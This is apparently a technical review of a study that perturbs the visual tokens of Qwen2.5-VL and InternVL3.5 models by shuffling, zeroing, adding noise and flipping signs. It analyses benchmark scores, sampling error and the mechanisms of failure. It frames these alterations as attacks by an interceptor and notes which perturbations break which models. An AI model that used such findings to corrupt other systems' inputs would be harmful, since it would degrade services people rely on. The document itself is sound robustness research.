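Of the four benchmarks, HallusionBench best distinguishes a model that writes fluently about an image it can't see from one that produces nonsense, because their scores differ by more than 50 points. The scores differ by only one or two points on OCRBench. On MMBench they differ by 16 to 19 points, but a preference for one answer letter can also close that gap.

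The MathVista scores are difficult to interpret. When every token is masked, the 3B and 7B models give no usable yes-or-no answers but still score about 17% on this benchmark. Perhaps they respond more sensibly to mathematical questions, or perhaps the extractor sometimes supplies an answer that the response does not contain. The responses would settle the matter, but Zhang and colleagues print no sample outputs, so a reader also can't tell whether a model that scored zero repeated one word, wrote fluent nonsense or refused to answer.

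### What a stable score can hide

A small loss of accuracy is also ambiguous. Lan and colleagues deleted visual tokens at random before they reached the language model. Removing 75% of them cost Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B only about 3 points on POPE. Two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-12B, even did slightly better than normal with 25% of the tokens gone. (The formula in the paper defines the ratio as the share of tokens kept, but the text and the figure caption treat it as the share removed. Only the second reading fits their observation that accuracy declined as the ratio rose.)

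This is partly because the encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens still describe some of what the deleted ones covered. Blacking out the image before it enters the encoder does much more harm. With 75% of the picture black, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 94% to 76% on POPE. Lan and colleagues stress that even this loss is small for so much missing image, and they consider the two results similar in kind. But the difference between the two losses suggests that deleting a token removes far less information than blacking out the corresponding part of the picture.

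Many questions also don't require much detail. Lan and colleagues took pictures that contained the object in question and blacked out only the object's pixels. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of "yes" answers fell only from 99% to 94%. The object's outline and the rest of the scene were still visible, which may be enough to suggest a baseball glove on a baseball field. The researchers then used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The correct answer was now always "no", but the six models they tested answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time.

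Accuracy can also stay the same while the model becomes less certain. The researchers tracked the decision margin,

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

which is positive when the model prefers "yes". The margin shrank when they hid or replaced the object, but often remained above zero, and then the answer did not change. An attack can weaken a model's grasp of an image in the same way without any effect on its score.

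The four alterations in the central study do not include deletion. Deletion shortens the token sequence, whereas masking leaves zero vectors in place. Whether tokens are deleted or altered, a small drop in a benchmark score is ambiguous. If altering 10% of the tokens hardly affects MMBench or HallusionBench, the model may be robust to the change, or the questions may not depend on the lost information. OCRBench gives better evidence because reading the company's name on a receipt requires more than a general impression of the image.

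### Sampling error and doubtful baselines

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. Two of their alterations involve randomness, since the attacker draws noise for one and shuffles positions for another. The tokens are also chosen at random unless the optimised method selects them. A second run would therefore give slightly different scores.

A benchmark is also only a sample of the questions one could ask. For an accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

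SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points either way. The corresponding figures for MMBench and HallusionBench are similar. Sampling error can't explain a fall of 60 points, but it matters for small differences, such as those between two models or between random and optimised selection.

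The comparison of a model with and without an attack can be more precise, because both runs use the same questions. What counts is how many answers change. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

On OCRBench, reordering 10% of the tokens lowered the 3B Qwen model's accuracy from 78.9% to 77.6%, a net loss of 13 questions. The published totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, so the standard error is uncertain. It is 0.4 points if the model lost 13 correct answers and gained none, which would make the fall clearly real, but 1.1 points if it lost 63 and gained 50, in which case chance could easily account for the result.

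The scores without any attack have a more serious problem. On MathVista, the 72B Qwen model scores 47.3%, lower than the 3B model's 56.4%. In the developers' own *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, the 72B model scores higher than the 3B model.

| Model | OCRBench, Zhang and colleagues | OCRBench, developers | MathVista, Zhang and colleagues | MathVista, developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.9% | 79.7% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
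| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 45.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.0% | 88.5% | 47.3% | 74.8% |

On OCRBench the gaps are at most 4.5 points. Differences of this size are common, and OpenCompass warns that VLMEvalKit is not designed to reproduce published figures exactly, partly because some models need their own prompt templates. A gap of 27.5 points is unusual. The InternVL family seems to have the same problem. Duan and colleagues list the predecessor model InternVL3-38B at 76.3% on MathVista, while InternVL3.5-38B gets 56.6% in the central study. On MMBench, the two models score almost the same, at 86.8% and 87.0%.

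(HallusionBench differs in the other direction, with 58.4% for the older model on the leaderboard and 75.1% for the newer one in the study. This is most likely a matter of definition, since the leaderboard averages the accuracy per question with the two stricter scores.)

Faulty answer extraction is a plausible cause of the low MathVista scores. Larger models tend to write out their working, and a toolkit with a weak or missing extractor would fail to find the answer in a long response. A length limit that cut off the final line would have the same effect. Either fault would lower the 72B model's score more than the 3B model's, which is consistent with the results, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

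The 72B model's MathVista results under attack are erratic too. It scores 35.8% with 30% of the tokens masked and 42.5% with 40% masked, although masking more tokens should lower the score. The difference is about three standard errors, even if the two runs are treated as independent. Another of the model's scores is 20.05%, which is impossible for 1,000 questions that are each either right or wrong. If the toolkit failed to read many of this model's answers before the attack, a change in the style or length of its responses could move the score as much as a change in its visual input. Its MathVista results are useful evidence only where the other three benchmarks agree.

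## Changing the order of the tokens

In a permutation attack, every vector that reaches the language model is a genuine output of the projector, but some arrive in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues select a random set of positions I and apply a derangement, a reordering that leaves no selected token where it was:

v̂_σ(i) = vᵢ for every i in I, with σ(i) ≠ i

For example, an image might have six tokens, A to F, on a grid of two rows and three columns. The attacker selects positions 1, 3 and 5 and moves A to position 3, C to position 5 and E to position 1.

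| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A B C | E B A |
| Row 2 | D E F | D C F |

No value has changed, but the language model assigns position by slot, so it now treats the top right corner of the image, C, as the middle of the bottom row. On the receipt, an attack on 10% of the tokens moves 122 of them by an average of about 12 rows and 12 columns. Because of the causal mask, moving a token also changes which other tokens it can attend to. A token moved from the end of the image to the start can attend to almost none of the other image tokens.

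### From 10% to 100%

Moving 10% of the tokens lowers 23 of the 24 scores in the central study, but 22 of the 24 stay within 2.2 points of the original. The other two are both on MathVista, where InternVL3.5-38B loses 4.1 points and Qwen2.5-VL-72B drops from 47.3% to 27.9%.

The 72B result is almost certainly an anomaly. On the other three benchmarks, the same attack lowers this model's scores by only 0.5 to 0.6 points. Its MathVista score then falls to 19.3% with 20% of the tokens moved and is back at 27.6% with 80% moved, which is hard to explain by growing disorder. The score before the attack was already doubtful, and Zhang and colleagues' *Replay Before You Reply* gives 73.5% for the same model on the same questions.

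Moving every token separates the two model families:

| Accuracy before → after moving all tokens | OCRBench | MMBench | HallusionBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.9 → 70.2 | 76.5 → 74.0 | 60.0 → 57.4 | 56.4 → 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7 → 77.7 | 79.9 → 77.4 | 65.2 → 61.4 | 45.4 → 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.0 → 78.7 | 88.4 → 86.1 | 69.6 → 64.8 | 47.3 → 26.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 → 22.6 | 81.0 → 70.1 | 69.1 → 60.1 | 49.9 → 32.9 |
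| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7 → 22.4 | 83.2 → 69.7 | 71.4 → 58.1 | 48.7 → 31.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.6 → 26.4 | 87.0 → 75.8 | 75.1 → 60.9 | 56.6 → 35.8 |

Shuffling the visual tokens lowers OCRBench scores by 5 to 9 points for the Qwen models and by about 60 for the InternVL models. Model size makes little difference within either family. If a system shuffled its tokens to hide the image from an eavesdropper, an InternVL server would have to restore the order before it could read a receipt, but a Qwen server would lose little accuracy if it skipped that step.

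The InternVL models' scores fall slowly at first as more tokens are moved. When an attacker moves a random share ρ of the tokens, the probability that two neighbours stay together is about (1 − ρ)², which is 81% at ρ = 0.1 but only 25% at ρ = 0.5. InternVL3.5-4B still scores 61.2% on OCRBench with half of its tokens moved, but only 30.8% with 80% moved.

Token order seems to matter much less on MMBench, where the InternVL models lose 11 to 13 points. If we treat the score with every token masked as the no-image score, a full shuffle removes only 17% to 20% of what the image contributes on MMBench, compared with 63% to 77% on the other three benchmarks. Many MMBench questions ask what is in the image, which a model can often tell from tokens in any order. The InternVL models also stay above their no-image scores on all four benchmarks, so they still answer questions and get some information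 from the image.

### The LLaVA experiment

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already shuffled all the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B after the projector and before the language model. This older open model represents an image as 576 visual tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on POPE, 0.33 on CV-Bench 2D, 0.85 on VQAv2 and 2.74 on GQA. They concluded that such models treat an image largely as a "bag of tokens", in which order hardly matters.

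A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the benchmarks are partly responsible. Qi and colleagues retrained the model with fewer and fewer visual tokens, down to a single averaged one, and the largest loss on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D was 8.5%. A single token has no order, so a benchmark on which the model does nearly as well with one token is a weak test of order, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, cite a LLaVA-1.5 experiment in which shuffling barely affected accuracy on CV-Bench but sharply lowered it on synthetic images that offered no shortcuts.

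An earlier paper, *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), also calls these models permutation invariant, although most of its benchmark scores fell when the tokens were shuffled. It describes the average loss for LLaVA-OneVision, which had 729 tokens, as "non-trivial".

### Do long vectors drown out position?

Qi and colleagues explain the small losses by the length of the visual tokens. They measured 5,000 image-text pairs and found lengths of roughly 10 to 1,000 for visual tokens, against 0.3 to 1 for word vectors. In their account, long visual tokens produce long keys and therefore huge attention scores. To keep its text coherent, the model learns in training to scale these scores down, until visual tokens receive little attention. The final step concerns φ, the angle that rotary encoding contributes to a score s. The attention weight a on a visual token responds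 to this angle as

∂a/∂φ = a · ( ∂s/∂φ − Σₖ aₖ ∂sₖ/∂φ )

When a is small, so is the response, and the model becomes insensitive to position.

The paper's explanation is wrong at its first step, because LLaVA-1.5's language model applies RMSNorm before attention. A visual token with 100 times the norm of a word vector is scaled to the same size as that vector before the model computes keys. The derivation in the paper's appendix omits this normalisation and assumes that queries and keys grow with the token's norm.

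The algebra in the last step is correct, but it shows only that the weight changes little in absolute terms when a is small. The ratio between the weights of two visual tokens is exp(sⱼ − sₖ), which does not depend on the total attention the image receives, so position can still decide which visual token gets the larger share.

The length of a token's vector could also matter because the layers' updates barely change the direction of a very long vector in the residual stream. The token therefore takes in very little information from its neighbours, at least in the early layers, so giving it different neighbours would do little harm.

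A retraining experiment is compatible with this version. When Qi and colleagues rescaled the visual tokens to the length of word vectors and retrained the model, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.9% on CV-Bench 2D and from 56.6% to 59.3% on their own synthetic test of spatial relations. The POPE score did not change. Length apparently has some effect on spatial questions, but Qi and colleagues did not shuffle the retrained model's tokens. If length suppresses position, shuffling should reduce that model's accuracy more than the original's. This version also can't yet explain the gap between Qwen and InternVL, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the token lengths for either family.

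### Order and position index

A permutation changes both a token's position index and its place in the causal order. Fan, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Random Wins All*, separated the two by reordering the visual tokens at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 while keeping each token's position code. Accuracy did not fall on any of six benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 58.2% to 58.6% on TextVQA, which requires reading, and from 86.1% to 87.4% on POPE.

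This suggests that a permutation does damage mainly by giving tokens the wrong index. The control is imperfect because Fan and colleagues also trained the models with the reordering, while an attacked model has had no such training. The Qwen results are still consistent with this explanation. A full shuffle completely changes the causal order there too, but it lowers the OCRBench score by at most 8.7 points in total.

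Adding coordinates to the tokens seems to help less than keeping the index. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) describes a model for three-dimensional scenes whose tokens encode their location in the room. Randomly reordering these tokens at every pass still lowered the model's overall score from 101.1 to 97.0, on a scale where an earlier model scores 100. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with a spread of less than one point.

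### Why InternVL depends more on order

Qwen's encoder may put so much information about position into the tokens that the index adds little. There is good evidence that the encoder does put much of this information into the tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, shuffled position indices in different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on What'sUp, a benchmark about where objects are. Shuffling the height and width indices in the encoder lowered its score by 77.7 points, while shuffling the indices in the language model, for both text and visual tokens, lowered it by 5.9. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) likewise reports that the layout of a scene can be recovered from the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5.

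InternVL's visual tokens also appear to carry position in their content. Cui and colleagues mirrored the encoder's position code without changing the pixels, so that the encoder treated each patch as if it were in the opposite column. On 84% to 93% of left-right questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B then gave the answer they give for a flipped image. Some of this effect is general disruption, since shifting the code by half the image also changed most answers. InternVL3's encoder also adds a learned position vector to each patch, which Qwen2.5-VL's does not. If position in the token's content were all that mattered, InternVL should withstand a shuffle at least as well as Qwen.

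The position index in the language model is a better candidate. Cui and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-VL assigns the width index to the slowest-rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. With a rotary base of 1,000,000, the usual value for Qwen2.5, even a move across the whole width of the receipt turns these pairs by at most 0.35 degrees. The fastest pairs follow the time index, which a shuffle doesn't change. A shuffle therefore noticeably affects only the pairs for height. Qwen's language model can barely distinguish columns by index, so it has presumably learned to rely on the tokens' content.

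InternVL3's single position index rises by 1 per token in the released code. If InternVL3.5 works the same way, shuffling an image of five tiles, or 1,280 tokens, shifts a token's index by more than 400 steps on average, which changes the rotation of every pair of coordinates in the rotary position encoding. Shuffling removes the precise information about order that the language model gets from this index.

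Two results suggest that the index is not the whole explanation. LLaVA-1.5 also has a one-dimensional index, but shuffling its tokens hardly changes its scores on the four benchmarks that Qi and colleagues used, though none of these is primarily a reading test. And when Cui and colleagues mirrored the indices in the language models, at most 2.8% of the left-right answers changed, including in InternVL3. However, mirroring keeps neighbouring tokens together, while a random shuffle scatters the pieces of a word across the image. A model could get the rough layout from the tokens' content and still need the index to put letters in order.

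(LLaVA-OneVision, another model with a one-dimensional index, would be a useful comparison. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested it, but according to the caption of their results table, the changes in its language model affected only text tokens. Their discussion describes one of the same changes as applying to visual tokens.)

Tiling is the other plausible cause. LLaVA-1.5 encodes the image as a whole. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the left-right effect comes from the four encoder layers that cover the whole image, mostly from the last one. InternVL's encoder, by contrast, processes one tile at a time, so a token can contain information about its place within the tile but not about which tile it came from. Only the order of the sequence supplies that. After a full shuffle, the tokens for the top left corners of five tiles have the same kind of position information, and nothing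 indicates which tile each came from.

Tiling might also contribute to the smaller losses on MMBench, if its images are smaller and fill fewer tiles. Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of tiles.

An experiment on InternVL3.5-8B could separate the two causes by shuffling tokens only within each tile, using OCRBench images that fill several tiles. Each token would stay in the right tile, where the encoder has already given it a position. If accuracy stayed high, the missing tile information would be the likely cause of the 60-point loss. If accuracy still fell sharply, the language model must rely on the index even for the order within a tile. A second run could keep each token's original index, as Fan and colleagues did, but without retraining, to show how much of the loss comes from the causal mask.

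## Erasing tokens and adding noise

Reordering leaves the values of the visual tokens alone. Masking replaces the selected tokens with zeros:

v̂ᵢ = 0 for every i in I

Setting the tokens to zero removes the information they carry, as Zhang and colleagues describe, but the language model still receives a vector of zeros at each of those positions. The zeros hardly affect some models, while others stop giving usable answers.

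### Why a zeroed token is not a removed one

Suppose a query in the first layer gives tokens A, B and C attention scores of 2, 1 and 3. The table shows how the attention weights change when C is erased in different ways.

| What happens to C | Score of C | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Removed | −∞ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Zeroed, no key bias | 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
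| Zeroed, key bias gives a score of 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

A zeroed token still takes a share of the attention, whereas a removed token is excluded from the softmax, as if its score were minus infinity. InternVL3.5's language models have no biases, so a zeroed token's key is zero and its score is 0 for every query. Since exp(0) = 1, the zeroed token gets about seven times as much weight as each genuine token if the genuine tokens score −2. Its value is also zero, so its share of the attention adds nothing to the output.

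Qwen2.5-VL very probably has biases in its key and value projections. The key of a zeroed token is then the key bias, rotated to the token's position, and its score depends on how well this vector matches the query. The score of 5 in the table is invented, but it shows how a single zeroed token could draw attention away from all the others. The value of a zeroed token is the value bias, so every zeroed token contributes the same vector.

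A zeroed token stays empty only until the first layer updates it. In InternVL3.5, its query is also zero, so it gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token, which produces a plain average of their values. The layer adds this average to a vector of zeros, so the token now consists entirely of the average. RMSNorm then rescales it to the standard size, and from the second layer on it has ordinary queries, keys and values. Two zeroed tokens that are close together average almost the same inputs, so they become nearly identical.

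A real visual token changes much more slowly because its vector is long compared with the layers' updates. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured an average length of 57 for Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens after the projector and 0.86 for its word vectors.

### From 10% to 90% masked

Masking 10% of the tokens lowers the InternVL3.5 models' scores by at most 1.8 points on any of the four benchmarks, but it lowers Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MMBench score from 79.87% to 24.69%.

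| MMBench accuracy by share masked | None | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 70.9 | 61.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9 | 24.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.0 | 80.0 | 78.8 | 76.0 | 73.1 | 60.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.2 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 61.2 |
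| InternVL3.5-38B | 87.0 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 73.5 |

With only a random tenth of their visual tokens, the InternVL models keep 67% to 80% of the image's contribution to their MMBench score, measured as the gain over the score with every token masked. On OCRBench they keep only 10% to 28%, because reading requires more detail.

Even reading withstands light masking, though. When the attacker masks 10% of the tokens, the InternVL models lose at most 1.6 points on OCRBench, although a word that spans five tokens has a 41% chance of losing at least one. The neighbouring tokens evidently contain enough information to make up for most of the missing ones.

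The 7B Qwen model fails differently. With 30% of its tokens masked, it scores only 2.5% on MMBench but still gets 45.5% on OCRBench, so it clearly receives visual information. InternVL3.5-4B has nearly the same OCRBench score (45.8%) with 70% of its tokens masked, but it still scores 73.1% on MMBench. The 3B Qwen model shows the same pattern as the 7B model when 70% of its tokens are masked, scoring 29.7% on OCRBench and 2.5% on MMBench.

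Masking 10% of the tokens lowers the 7B model's HallusionBench score from 65.2% to 29.3%. This is far below the 50% or so expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often stops giving a usable yes or no. If its usable answers were as accurate as before, about 55% of its responses were unusable. With half the tokens masked, it answers none of the 951 questions correctly.

MMBench's circular scoring makes the first drop look larger than it is. If errors in the four rounds were independent, a fall from 80% to 25% would correspond to a fall from about 95% to 70% in a single round. That drop is still far larger than any InternVL model's.

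The 72B model tolerates masking almost as well as the InternVL models, so not every Qwen model has this weakness. Oddly, its MMBench score drops to 75.2% with 60% masked but recovers to 80.7% with 80% masked. The difference is more than three standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

### The noise is much longer than the token

Gaussian perturbation adds random noise to each selected token:

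v̂ᵢ = vᵢ + ‖vᵢ‖ εᵢ,  εᵢ drawn from N(0, I)

Here εᵢ is a vector of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying the noise by the token's length keeps it consistent with the token's original scale and makes it less conspicuous.

The calculation shows otherwise. The squared length of ε is

‖ε‖² = ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_d²

Each square averages 1, so the sum averages d, and the length of ε is about √d. This gives the factor of 45 for the 3B Qwen model. The standard deviation is only 0.7, so nearly all draws have about the same length. The factor is 60 for the 7B model and 90 for the 72B. The InternVL models have widths of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120, which give factors of 51, 64 and 72. At the 7B model's width, a token of length 57 would grow to about 3,400.

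Dividing ε by √d would make the noise as long as the token, so the altered token would be only about 1.4 times its original length. This would fit the remark about scale, but the printed formula doesn't include the division.

The printed formula also leaves almost nothing of the original direction. If z is the component of ε along the token, the cosine between the altered token and the original is approximately

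cos(v̂, v) ≈ (1 + z) / √d

Since z is standard normal, the cosine averages 0.022 for d = 2,048 and is negative in about 16% of cases. The original accounts for about 0.05% of the altered token's squared length. RMSNorm removes the excess length before the first layer processes the token, so Gaussian perturbation in effect replaces the token with a random vector.

This assumes that the experiments used the formula as printed, which the results indirectly support. With noise on every token, the six models score between 0% and 1.7% on OCRBench, about the same as with every token masked. Under the gentler version, the noised tokens would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the originals, and the models would probably still read some of the text. Confirming which version produced the results would require checking the code.

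Visual tokens enter the residual stream as longer vectors than text tokens, so each layer's update barely changes their direction. Li and colleagues found that visual tokens changed direction less from layer to layer than text tokens did in all the models they examined.

An update of length 20 at right angles to an average Qwen2.5-VL token turns it by 19 degrees, but the same update turns a noised token of length 3,400 by only 0.3 degrees. The first layer fills a zeroed token with information from its context, whereas a noised token may therefore pass through many layers before it changes noticeably. Until then, later tokens that attend to it keep receiving information computed from nearly the same random vector.

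### How the damage from noise grows

| OCRBench accuracy, masking / noise | Unaltered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.9 | 73.5 / 66.8 | 45.9 / 38.6 | 9.9 / 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7 | 75.0 / 75.5 | 4.6 / 44.4 | 0.0 / 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.0 | 82.9 / 16.4 | 65.3 / 18.4 | 28.0 / 5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 79.7 / 79.0 | 65.2 / 57.4 | 12.2 / 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7 | 81.7 / 79.3 | 60.8 / 29.6 | 9.8 / 2.8 |
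| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.6 | 85.7 / 84.2 | 76.5 / 71.0 | 25.4 / 17.1 |

Adding noise to 10% of the tokens lowers the 72B Qwen model's score from 84.0% to 16.4%, while InternVL3.5-38B's score only falls from 86.6% to 84.2%. The Qwen model's score then stays between 15% and 20% until 60% of the tokens are noisy, so nearly all the damage to it on this benchmark comes from the first 10%. Finding where the damage begins would require tests with 1% or 2% of the tokens. On MMBench, the Qwen model's score declines slightly more gradually, to 32.4% with 10% of the tokens noisy, 5.9% with 20% and 0.9% with 30%.

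The InternVL models lose at most 3.4 points at the 10% ratio on OCRBench, MMBench and HallusionBench, and at most 5.8 on MathVista. But InternVL3.5-8B reads only half as well with half its tokens noisy as with half of them masked. With noise on every token, it scores 18.2% on HallusionBench, compared with 53.1% when every token is set to zero, so a large amount of noise also seems to disrupt its answering. The 4B and 38B models still score above 50% in the same test.

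Of the three Qwen models, the 72B model is the least sensitive to zeroed tokens and the most sensitive to noise. The 7B model is the most sensitive to zeroed tokens but, on OCRBench, the least sensitive to noise. Neither model size nor a general weakness of the Qwen family can explain both results.

### Lost content or inserted content

Masking and noise both erase almost all of the original content of the tokens they alter. When they do very different amounts of damage with the same number of tokens, the difference must come mainly from what they insert.

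The 72B model's MMBench results show the difference most clearly. The model loses one correct answer out of 1,142 when 10% of its tokens are masked, and 723 when noise is added to 10%. It can evidently answer these questions without the content of a random tenth of its tokens, so the random vectors must cause nearly all of the loss from noise.

The same reasoning applies to the 7B model, with the roles of noise and masking reversed. Noise on 10% of its tokens lowers the MMBench score by 17.4 points, so missing content can explain at most about 17 of the 55 points lost to masking. The other 38 or so must come from the zero vectors themselves, which act on this model as harmful input rather than as an absence of input.

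The bound assumes that the inserted vectors never help, which seems safe. But the two kinds of damage may not simply add up, since a model disrupted by noise may depend more on the missing tokens than an undisturbed one would. Zhang and colleagues drew the positions at random, so the averages are a poor guide to an attack on chosen tokens, such as the few that show the total on a receipt. The argument is also weaker at high ratios. With 90% of the tokens masked, even the most tolerant model loses more than half of its OCRBench score, and lost content is enough to explain that drop.

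Experiments that actually remove tokens, such as Lan and colleagues' tests on POPE, give similar results. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) tested the 7B Qwen model itself, removing between 25% and 87.5% of its visual tokens, those with the least information, at various layers of the language model. On MME, a general benchmark, the pruned model nearly matched or exceeded the original's score at every ratio. On TextVQA, which requires reading, it beat the original at all four ratios when tokens were removed after layer 21.

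These results don't directly show what a man in the middle could do, because the researchers chose the tokens carefully and a token removed at layer 21 has already passed information to other tokens. A direct comparison would remove the same random 10% before the first layer, keep the position indices of the remaining tokens, and run the same MMBench questions. If the 7B model then scored close to 80%, the zeros would clearly be the cause of the damage.

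### Why zeros might break the 7B model

No published experiment explains the collapse, but there are several plausible causes.

The key bias is one possible cause. If the 7B model's bias matches common queries well, zeroed tokens would attract attention that should go to the question or to the instruction about the answer format. The 3B and 72B models probably have biases too, but each model learns its own, so the effect could differ in size. One test is to measure how much attention the zeroed positions receive. Another is to set their attention scores to minus infinity in just the first layer, the only one where their keys consist entirely of the bias. Accuracy should then recover if the bias is the cause.

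The lack of length could also be the problem. A zeroed token consists only of what the first layers add to it, and the 7B model may handle the result badly. A test could shrink the selected tokens to a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of their length while keeping their direction. RMSNorm would give the first layer nearly the same input each time, unless the tokens became so short that ε mattered. A fall in accuracy would show that short tokens are harmful even when they contain the right information.

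A third explanation involves massive activations, which are entries in a token's vector that grow to thousands of times the typical size. A token with such a spike often becomes an attention sink, which draws an unusually large share of the attention. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) studied these spikes in 25 vision-language models. Language models normally form a spike at or near the start of the text. Almost any sufficiently short vector triggers one when it is the model's first token, because the first token can attend only to itself. If zeroed visual tokens, which have length zero, also triggered spikes, they could disrupt attention throughout the model.

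The available evidence suggests that erasing visual tokens or adding noise does not make them develop spikes. When Ngnawé and colleagues filled the image positions with zeros or Gaussian vectors in Qwen3-4B, the language model behind InternVL3.5-4B, no visual token developed a spike. The three Qwen models in the central study formed no visual spikes on 300 ordinary photographs or when the researchers added noise to the pixels. But nobody has looked for spikes in the 7B model with zeroed tokens. Its language model forms spikes in entries 458 and 2,570, so recording the values of these two entries during a run with zeroed tokens would be enough to check.

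Spikes also seem to do little harm where they occur. InternVL3.5-8B forms one on 62% of ordinary images. In two examples, Ngnawé and colleagues shrank a block of 25 of the model's 256 tokens to a tenth of their length, and the spike moved into the block. Masking a tenth of the tokens may well have a similar effect, but it lowers this model's score by at most 1.8 points. When the researchers created or removed spikes by slightly changing the pixels, at least 93% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same in every model.

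### Why noise might break the 72B model

The 72B model needs a different explanation, because zeros barely affect it. The length of the noise can't be the whole cause, since InternVL3.5-38B receives noise 72 times as long as its tokens and is hardly affected at the 10% ratio. The lack of QK-Norm is a better candidate. Without it, the 72B model's attention scores have no limit, so a random direction may produce an extreme score in any of its 80 layers. Replacing the selected tokens with random vectors of the original length would show whether direction alone is enough to cause the damage, and multiplying the intact tokens by 90 would test the effect of length.

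Numerical overflow is another possibility. The common 16-bit format float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and a single infinite value can make all later calculations meaningless. In a noised token, each entry is typically as large as the length of the original token. This is harmless for a token of length 57, but *LatentLens* (2026) found visual tokens longer than 100,000 in some models built on Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Noise would push many entries of such a token past the limit.

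Qwen's models have had such errors before. On Hugging Face, the user als-991011 reported in *when i use torch.float16,i face this problem* that Qwen2-VL produced infinite or undefined probabilities in float16, and another user described output consisting of exclamation marks. Both solved the problem by switching to a different attention implementation.

This is weak evidence for the 72B model, and the flat OCRBench curve is evidence against overflow in a few very long tokens. If those tokens were the cause, accuracy should keep falling as the share of altered tokens rises from 10% to 50%, because the noise becomes more likely to hit one of them. A simple test would be to repeat the run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a far larger range, which should restore most of the accuracy if overflow is the cause.

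## Reversing the sign of tokens, at random and at chosen positions

A sign flip multiplies every number in the selected tokens by minus one:

v̂ᵢ = −vᵢ for every i in I

Reversing the sign of the token (3, −4) gives (−3, 4). Its length is still 5, but it moves a distance of ‖v̂ᵢ − vᵢ‖ = 2‖vᵢ‖ = 10, the farthest a vector can move without changing its length.

A flipped token does not represent the opposite of what the image shows. For example, no patch corresponds to the negative of a token that represents part of the word "TOTAL" on the receipt. Ngnawé and colleagues describe the tokens that projectors produce as highly correlated, so a flipped token probably points away from most of its neighbours.

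### What the first layer does with a flipped token

RMSNorm passes the minus sign on, since RMSNorm(−x) = −RMSNorm(x). In a model without biases, the token's query, key and value then all change sign. Rotary encoding only rotates queries and keys, so it preserves the change, and so does QK-Norm, which is itself an RMSNorm. What happens to an attention score s depends on which of the two tokens the attacker has flipped:

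| Token that supplies the query | Token that supplies the key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | s |
| Unaltered | Flipped | −s |
| Flipped | Unaltered | −s |
| Flipped | Flipped | s |

The attacker doesn't change the question, so the queries from its tokens are unaltered. Suppose visual tokens A and B have scores of 2 and 1 for one of these queries, and the attacker reverses the sign of a third token, C.

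| Score of C, before → after | Weight of C, before → after |
|---|---|
| 3 → −3 | 0.67 → 0.005 |
| 0 → 0 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| −3 → 3 | 0.005 → 0.67 |

If the query would have attended strongly to C, flipping C is much like removing it. Flipping does more damage when C would have received little attention, because C then takes two-thirds of the attention and adds its value with the wrong sign. Most of an image is irrelevant to most questions, so if a model suppresses irrelevant tokens with strongly negative scores, flipping tokens at random will make it attend to many of them.

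Biases break this symmetry. The key of a flipped token becomes −W_k x + b_k, so the token's contribution to the score changes sign but the bias's does not. In an invented example, the token contributes −18 to a score and the bias contributes 20, which gives 2. After the flip, the score is 18 + 20 = 38. An ordinary score can therefore be the sum of two large terms that nearly cancel, and a flip makes them add up. Nobody has published the two terms for the models in the central study. Biases also mean that flipping both tokens doesn't restore the original score.

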